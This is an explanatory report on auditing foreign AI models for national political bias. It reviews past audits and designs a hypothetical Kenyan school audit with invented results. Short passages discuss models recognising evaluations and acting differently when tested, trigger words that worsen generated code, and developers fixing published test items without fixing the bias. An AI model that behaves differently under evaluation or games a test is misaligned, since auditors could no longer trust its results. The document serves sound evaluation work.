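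Both companies say they can't show intent. Hirundo used only one task, chosen because it had shown the clearest gap in a trial of eleven tasks. All three companies have a commercial interest in such findings, and Booz Allen wants the American government to ban Chinese models from its systems. Someone without a commercial interest should repeat the tests with clients that matter elsewhere, such as the Philippine coast guard or a bank in Nairobi.

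These gaps may not show up in a political audit. In *R1dacted*, the version of R1 built on Llama 70B censored only 0.15% of the prompts. CrowdStrike found that the same version's code often varied with the trigger words even more than the full model's did.

### What a clean audit leaves open

A model may also behave differently when a prompt looks like a test, and the models in Törnberg and Schimmel's study usually assumed that an unidentified user was a researcher. Jiralerspong and Bricken mention that Anthropic compared versions of Claude Sonnet 4.5 to track how behaviours linked to recognising evaluations emerged during training. This shows that models can learn to recognise tests, but it doesn't show that any of them hides a national leaning from auditors. A model could hide one without anyone planning it, because training on exam-like questions, which China's rules encourage, may make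 it careful only with questions of that kind.

A clean result applies only to prompts like the ones in the audit. If a model shows no bias in 300 varied prompts, the tester can be 95% confident that it would show bias in fewer than 1% of similar prompts. But if the bias depends on a phrase that occurs in one of every 10,000 real requests, a random sample of 300 requests has only about a 3% chance of including that phrase.

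Small differences in quality are just as easy to miss. A tester would need roughly 400 programs with the trigger and 400 without it to have an 80% chance of detecting the rise in flawed code that CrowdStrike reported, from 19% to 27.2%. An audit with 50 of each would usually miss a rise of that size.

Looking inside the model helps a little, because the tester doesn't have to guess the trigger. The crosscoder that compared the OpenAI and DeepSeek models also revealed a mechanism for refusing copyrighted material, which the researchers hadn't known to look for. But it found narrower political features, such as one for Taiwan's status, in only some of its runs, so it could easily miss a rare trigger. The method also requires access to the model's activations, which outsiders don't have for closed services such as ChatGPT.

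## How a third country could test a foreign model

Governments, companies and research groups have audited foreign models for national bias. Most looked for Chinese bias in Chinese models, and many had an interest in finding it. A third country can reuse their methods, but it should look for American bias just as carefully and ask the questions its own people would ask.

### What testers have tried so far

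In September 2025 the US Commerce Department's Center for AI Standards and Innovation (CAISI) reported that DeepSeek's models echoed four times as many misleading Chinese Communist Party narratives as American models did. That ratio means little without the underlying rates, some of which appear in TechRepublic's *DeepSeek AI Models Are Easier to Hack Than US Rivals, Warn Researchers*. On one set of questions, DeepSeek V3.1 agreed with such narratives in 5% of its English answers and 12% of its Chinese ones.

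CAISI later used a list of party talking points for each question and scored an answer by the share it agreed with. An answer that agreed with one of four points scored 25%. Kimi K2 Thinking, which CAISI tested in November 2025, averaged about 26% in Chinese and 7% in English, and scored very low in Spanish and Arabic. By contrast, *Controlling information in the age of AI* describes a test of three Chinese chatbots on about 30 topics, in which answers in English, French and Japanese were almost identical to those in Mandarin. Because results can differ by language, a country has to test in its own languages.

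CAISI's lists contain only the Chinese Communist Party's claims, because its instructions are to examine Chinese models for party talking points and censorship. A model that repeated Washington's justification for invading Iraq would not lose points. The Commerce Department also promotes American technology. When it released the DeepSeek results, Commerce Secretary Howard Lutnick said that "relying on foreign AI is dangerous and shortsighted", which for a Kenyan would also be a reason to avoid ChatGPT.

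Other countries can't count on CAISI to continue this work. Its 2026 reports on DeepSeek V4 Pro and GLM-5.2 between them cover topics such as capability, cost and security, but neither covers political bias. In August 2026, the senior Democrat on a congressional committee on China asked the Commerce Secretary why CAISI had stopped reporting results on propaganda (Khanna, 2026).

Estonia's Foreign Intelligence Service asked DeepSeek about Estonia itself, a test other countries could copy. According to its report, *Chinese artificial intelligence distorts perceptions* (2026), the model conceals key information and inserts Chinese propaganda when it discusses Estonia's security. Estonians choosing between models would also need to know how an American model answers the same questions. The service's job is to warn of threats, so it has more reason to publish a bad result than a good one.

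Sweden's Psychological Defence Agency, whose job is to counter foreign influence, paid the China Media Project for a broader study. The researchers tested models from ten companies, including foreign models built on Chinese ones, and found some official Chinese guidance in every company's models. The study is qualitative, and the researchers asked a question three times only when they had reasonable doubts about the first answer. This can skew the results because a tester who expects propaganda is less likely to doubt an answer that contains it.

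The German company Aleph Alpha published a much larger test in September 2026. Jarvis AI's *Čínské AI někdy odpoví propagandou, jindy raději odmítne* (2026) reports that the test used 967 hand-picked questions on subjects sensitive in China. Six Chinese models gave balanced answers to between 17% and 41% of the questions, compared with 70% for Claude Sonnet 5 and 92% for Mistral Small. The gap between the two Western models is nearly as wide as the range among the Chinese ones, so knowing where a model was built is a poor substitute for testing it. Aleph Alpha sells "sovereign AI" to governments and benefits from such findings. Its test also has no matching questions on subjects awkward for the United States or Germany.

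A good score for one model may not hold for its maker's other models. In *Europe, we have a problem*, Mendès France (2026) collected 4,409 answers on subjects sensitive in China. Mistral Medium answered "no" or denied the existence of camps in Xinjiang in 69 of 70 answers in Chinese, but in none of ten in French and English.

In late 2024, Singapore's media regulator had people from nine Asian countries test four models for cultural bias by looking for stereotypes in English and in their own languages. Local testers can recognise an insult or a false assumption that a foreign judge would miss. But the testers were trying to provoke biased answers, so their results can't show how often ordinary users would see them. Singapore also had a stake in the outcome because it had funded one of the models, SEA-LION.

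### Local models need the same test

Choosing a local model may not free a government from American or Chinese bias. When Mendès France asked Amália, Portugal's publicly funded model, about the Xinjiang camps, the Uyghurs, Mao and the shootings of June 1989, it answered "no" in 26 of 36 replies. EuroLLM, the European model that Amália is built on, never did. Amália's developers had used DeepSeek to generate some of its safety data and an Alibaba tool to sort them, so the denials may have come from those data. But 36 answers on four subjects are a small sample, and nobody has retrained Amália without those data to check.

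Aleph Alpha suspects a similar cause in an American model, Nvidia's Nemotron Cascade 2, which followed the Chinese party line in 17% of its answers. DeepSeek and Qwen helped produce about 3,500 of the 9.3 million records in its later training. This cause is also unproven. A model can also lose the bias of the model it was distilled from. *Censorship in Chinese AI models can be undone, new research shows* (Albergotti, 2026) describes a DeepSeek model that found no evidence of Uyghur detention camps, while a model distilled from it answered that the evidence showed "internment-type facilities".

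A local model may also favour the local government. The China Media Project tested a model that a university in the United Arab Emirates had built on Qwen. Its English answers described abuses in prisons that the Emirates ran in Yemen, but its Arabic answers called the same information unreliable. An audit of a local model therefore needs to include questions about the country that commissioned the model.

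### An audit for Kenya

Suppose Kenya's education ministry wants an assistant for secondary schools and has three candidates: a closed American model, an open-weight Chinese model, and a model that a company in Nairobi built on the Chinese one. The ministry isn't a neutral tester, because China lent Kenya much of the money for its Mombasa–Nairobi railway and the United States has long paid for HIV treatment there. A university could run the audit instead, and the ministry could agree in advance to publish the results.

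The audit needs four sets of questions.

| Set | Example | Purpose |
|---|---|---|
| Sensitive | What happened to the protesters in Beijing in June 1989? | Finds withheld or slanted facts |
| Matched harmless | What happened at the 1990 Asian Games in Beijing? | Checks whether the model knows little about the place and period |
| Country-swapped | Should Kenya accept this port loan from China? | Shows whether the lender's name changes the advice |
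| Everyday norms | How do I appeal against a tax bill? | Shows whose rules and customs the model assumes |

The sensitive questions should include subjects that embarrass the United States, such as the CIA's secret prisons, and subjects that embarrass Kenya, such as the police killings of protesters in June 2024. The terms of the port loan should stay the same whether the lender is China, the United States, Japan or an invented country. Testers can check replies to the historical questions against documented facts, but only Kenyans can judge whether a reply about everyday life suits a Kenyan school.

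The main languages are English and Swahili. A question in English doesn't indicate that the user is Kenyan, and one in Swahili could also come from Tanzania, so half of the everyday questions should name Kenya. Two people should translate the questions independently. Adding some questions in Chinese would help identify the causes of any bias, but those answers shouldn't affect the ministry's choice, since few pupils will write in Chinese. CEPA describes a test of only seven questions on the war in Ukraine, in which DeepSeek answered mostly accurately in English and Ukrainian but endorsed Kremlin claims in several Russian replies.

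The questions should also look like the ones pupils write, including their spelling mistakes. The China Media Project found that some models that had been retrained to remove Chinese guidance followed it again when a sensitive question contained a typo.

The main test should use the exact version that schools would get, with the same host, settings and system prompt. Testers can then put a smaller set of questions to a local copy and to the developer's own service to see how the access route affects the answers. Neither route always gives fuller answers. The China Media Project reports that Kimi K2 Thinking answered sensitive questions more fully on the company's website than elsewhere, while DeepSeek often refused to answer them on its website.

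Testing open-weight models takes extra care, because an intermediary such as OpenRouter may switch between hosting companies without notice. Some hosts also compress a model to save memory, and compression has sometimes brought back censorship that other developers had removed. When CAISI's *Assessment of Z.ai's GLM-5.2* (2026) used a compressed copy, the testers first reproduced two of the developer's published benchmark results to check that the copy worked. The Kenyan testers could run the same check.

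The testers should ask each model every question five times, not just repeat the ones with surprising answers. They should start a new conversation each time, because earlier messages affect later answers, and mix the order of the questions so that a change in the service doesn't affect just one set.

Kenyans from different regions and with different political views should then rate the answers without knowing which model wrote them, so the testers need to remove clues such as "I am Qwen". Two people should rate every answer independently, checking the facts against a prepared list and recording separately whether the model refused, favoured one side or gave advice that wouldn't work in Kenya. A few planted answers, some balanced and some plainly slanted towards Washington or Beijing, would show whether the raters notice both kinds of bias.

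A third country could use a language model to count refusals, but it shouldn't use one to judge what is fair. In *Attempting to quantify Chinese bias in open source LLMs*, the model that scored as least biased was closely related to the model used as the judge.

The testers should also decide in advance how to count refusals. Ozerov lets readers treat them as neutral or as favourable to China, or leave them out. This choice may change a model's rank, so the Kenyan audit should publish the results all three ways.

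### How many questions are enough?

The number depends on the smallest difference that would matter to the ministry. Suppose it wants to detect a difference between a model that slants 24% of its answers and one that slants 14%. It accepts a 5% risk of finding a difference where none exists and wants an 80% chance of detecting a real one. For two shares p₁ and p₂, the usual formula is:

answers per group = (1.96 + 0.84)² × [p₁(1 − p₁) + p₂(1 − p₂)] ÷ (p₁ − p₂)²

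The 1.96 comes from the 5% risk and the 0.84 from the 80% chance. With these shares, the result is 7.84 × (0.1824 + 0.1204) ÷ 0.01, or about 238 answers from each model.

This assumes that every answer is independent, but five answers to one question tend to resemble each other. A model that refuses to discuss Tiananmen once will probably refuse again. The correlation between runs measures this resemblance. At 0, a repeat provides as much information as a new question, and at 1 it provides none. The testers have to multiply the 238 answers by:

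1 + (runs per question − 1) × correlation

With five runs and a correlation of 0.5, this is 1 + 4 × 0.5 = 3. Each model must therefore give about 714 answers, which takes 143 questions. The table shows how the number of runs affects the work.

| Runs per question | Answers per model | Questions |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | 238 | 238 |
| 2 | 357 | 179 |
| 5 | 714 | 143 |
| 10 | 1,309 | 131 |

Running each question more than five times only slightly reduces the number of questions needed, and it creates many more answers to rate. Even with unlimited runs, the testers would need 119 questions. Five runs are a reasonable compromise because some filters block an answer only occasionally. The correlation of 0.5 is a guess, which the testers should check in a pilot. If it is 0.8, the audit needs 200 questions run five times each, or about 1,000 answers per model.

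The ministry needs the difference-in-differences from the crossed design to learn whether switching from English to Swahili changes the Chinese model's answers more than the American model's. This calculation combines four uncertain percentages instead of two, so detecting a 10-point difference takes roughly twice as many answers per group, or about 1,430 answers to 286 questions. With three models and two languages, the total is 8,580 answers. If two people each spend two minutes on every answer, the rating takes about 570 hours.

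The 286 questions cover only one subject. If the ministry wants equally precise results for questions that are sensitive in China and questions that are sensitive in the United States, it needs 286 of each. It could use 143 of each, but it would then reliably detect only differences of about 14 points or more.

These calculations slightly overstate the work needed, because all the models answer the same questions and a hard question affects each of them. But an audit that makes twenty comparisons will find about one false difference by chance. The testers should name their main comparisons beforehand and treat the rest as leads to check.

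### Matching results to causes

Because a single percentage can't identify the cause of a bias, the testers have to look at which questions produce it, whether it changes with the language, and which other models share it.

| Cause | Typical pattern | Evidence against it |
|---|---|---|
| Deliberate steering | Strong on subjects that a rule or developer wants to control and weak on harmless matches; similar across languages; the model has the facts but withholds them | The base model shows the same bias |
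| Corpus bias | Changes with the language; unrelated models shift in the same direction; often already present in base models | Only one developer's models show it |
| Inherited default | Resembles a parent model or a source of training data, even in its wording; differs from unrelated models | Neither the parent model nor the training data shows it |
| Test artefact | Changes with the answer format, translation, judge or host; also appears with invented countries or harmless questions | It persists when the testers change these things |

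Each pattern has exceptions. A developer may steer only the model's Chinese answers, and a corpus bias may result from government censorship of the training text. A bias can also have more than one cause.

### A fairly clear result

Suppose the audit produces the invented results below. The first three columns give the share of answers that withhold or slant facts. The last gives the share of everyday questions, asked in English without mentioning Kenya, that the model answers with American rules.

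| Model | Sensitive in China, English | Sensitive in China, Swahili | Matched harmless | Everyday, US rules |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| American | 7% | 9% | 4% | 31% |
| Chinese | 41% | 43% | 5% | 35% |
| Kenyan | 33% | 34% | 6% | 12% |

The Chinese model fails on about two-fifths of the sensitive questions in both languages but on only 5% of the harmless ones, so the cause is probably not a general lack of knowledge about China. If a local copy also names the Goddess of Democracy when the testers reword the question about 1989, then the model contains facts that it usually leaves out of its answers. These results, together with China's rules, would point to deliberate steering.

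The Kenyan model probably inherited its bias. It fails on many of the same questions as its parent model and sometimes uses the same sentences, although the company in Nairobi isn't subject to Chinese rules. The company's own training has apparently weakened the bias a little.

The results on the everyday questions are harder to explain. The American and Chinese models each answer about a third of them as if American rules applied, and the audit doesn't show whether English web text or shared training data is the cause. The Kenyan model does this much less often, perhaps because its developer added Kenyan legal text.

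The ministry can use these results without knowing every cause. The Kenyan model is the best choice for lessons on tax or employment but a poor one for modern Chinese history. The ministry could ask the company to retrain the inherited part and then repeat the sensitive questions. It could also tell the American model, in the system prompt, that all users are in Kenya and check whether the 31% falls. It would need the results on American and Kenyan subjects before choosing either model.

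### An ambiguous result

Now suppose the testers ask about China's loans and building projects in Africa, and the raters record how often an answer is too favourable to China. These numbers are also invented.

| Model | English | Swahili | Change in points |
|---|---|---|---|
| American | 13% | 19% | +6 |
| Chinese | 14% | 24% | +10 |
| Kenyan | 14% | 22% | +8 |

The Chinese model rises by 10 points and the American model by 6, so the difference-in-differences is only 4 points. Someone who looked only at the Chinese model might blame its developer for the rise. With 286 questions and five runs each, the 95% margin of error is about 7 points either way. The true difference could therefore lie anywhere between −3 and +11, so the developer may have no effect on the shift or a fairly large one.

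All three models move in the same direction, as one would expect from corpus bias. China's state radio publishes in Swahili, and there is far less Swahili text than English text to balance it. But a poor translation would produce the same pattern. If the translator used *msaada* (help or aid) instead of *mkopo* (loan) for China's loans, the question itself would favour China. A question in Swahili may also prompt the models to give an East African view of Chinese lending, or the raters may apply a different standard in each language.

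Three further tests would narrow this down:

- Use the second translator's version. If the shift disappears, the original wording probably caused it.
- State in both languages that the user is a pupil in Nairobi. If the gap closes, the models were probably guessing who was asking.
- Replace China with the United States or Japan. If the Swahili answers are kinder to every lender, the models aren't favouring China in particular.

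The testers should publish the result as unexplained until they have run all three checks. If the shift remains after all three, corpus bias becomes the most likely explanation, although the Kenyan model could have inherited part of its shift from its parent model. The ministry doesn't have to wait for the checks, because the three models differ too little on this subject to give it a strong reason to choose one over another.

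### When only a closed service is available

The American model in this audit is closed, so the testers can't examine its base model, inspect its internals or separate the model from its filters. Without the company's records, they can rarely show that a default was inherited.

To measure what pupils would see, testers should use ordinary accounts on Kenyan connections as well as the programming interface, because the app may add its own instructions or adapt to the user's location. If the two routes give different answers, something other than the model's parameters may be responsible. Testers can also turn off web search where the service allows it, and record any answer that appears and then vanishes.

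The company may change the service during the test. To detect this, the testers could ask the same twenty questions every day. If the answers change suddenly, they should analyse the results from before and after the change separately.

A ministry that buys the service for a whole school system can ask for more than an ordinary user can. It could require the company to name the models and main datasets it built on, keep one version available for a fixed period, and announce changes to the system prompt or filters. It could also ask for confidential access without the filters. If the company refuses, the ministry can still compare the answers, but it shouldn't claim to know why they differ.

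### Testing again after an update

An audit covers one version of a model, and later versions may be more biased. China Media Project's *China's Global AI Firewall* (2025) reports that DeepSeek's R1-0528, released in May 2025, was the most strictly controlled version the company had published yet. It gave stock official answers to sensitive questions more consistently than earlier versions. A school that tested the original R1 in January could not have predicted this change from its results.

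A new system prompt, filter, search tool or host can also change the answers, even if the model keeps its name. An advantage of open-weight models is that a copy downloaded to the ministry's own computers stays the same until someone changes it. Its knowledge still goes out of date, so the ministry should add questions about recent events from time to time.

The repeat should reuse most of the original questions, and raters should judge old and new answers together without knowing which are which. CAISI expanded its question set between its DeepSeek and Kimi tests, and warns that the scores in the two reports aren't directly comparable. The Kenyan testers could keep a fixed core of 143 questions and report results on any new ones separately. They should keep part of the core secret, because published questions may end up in training data, and a developer could then correct those answers without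 correcting the bias.
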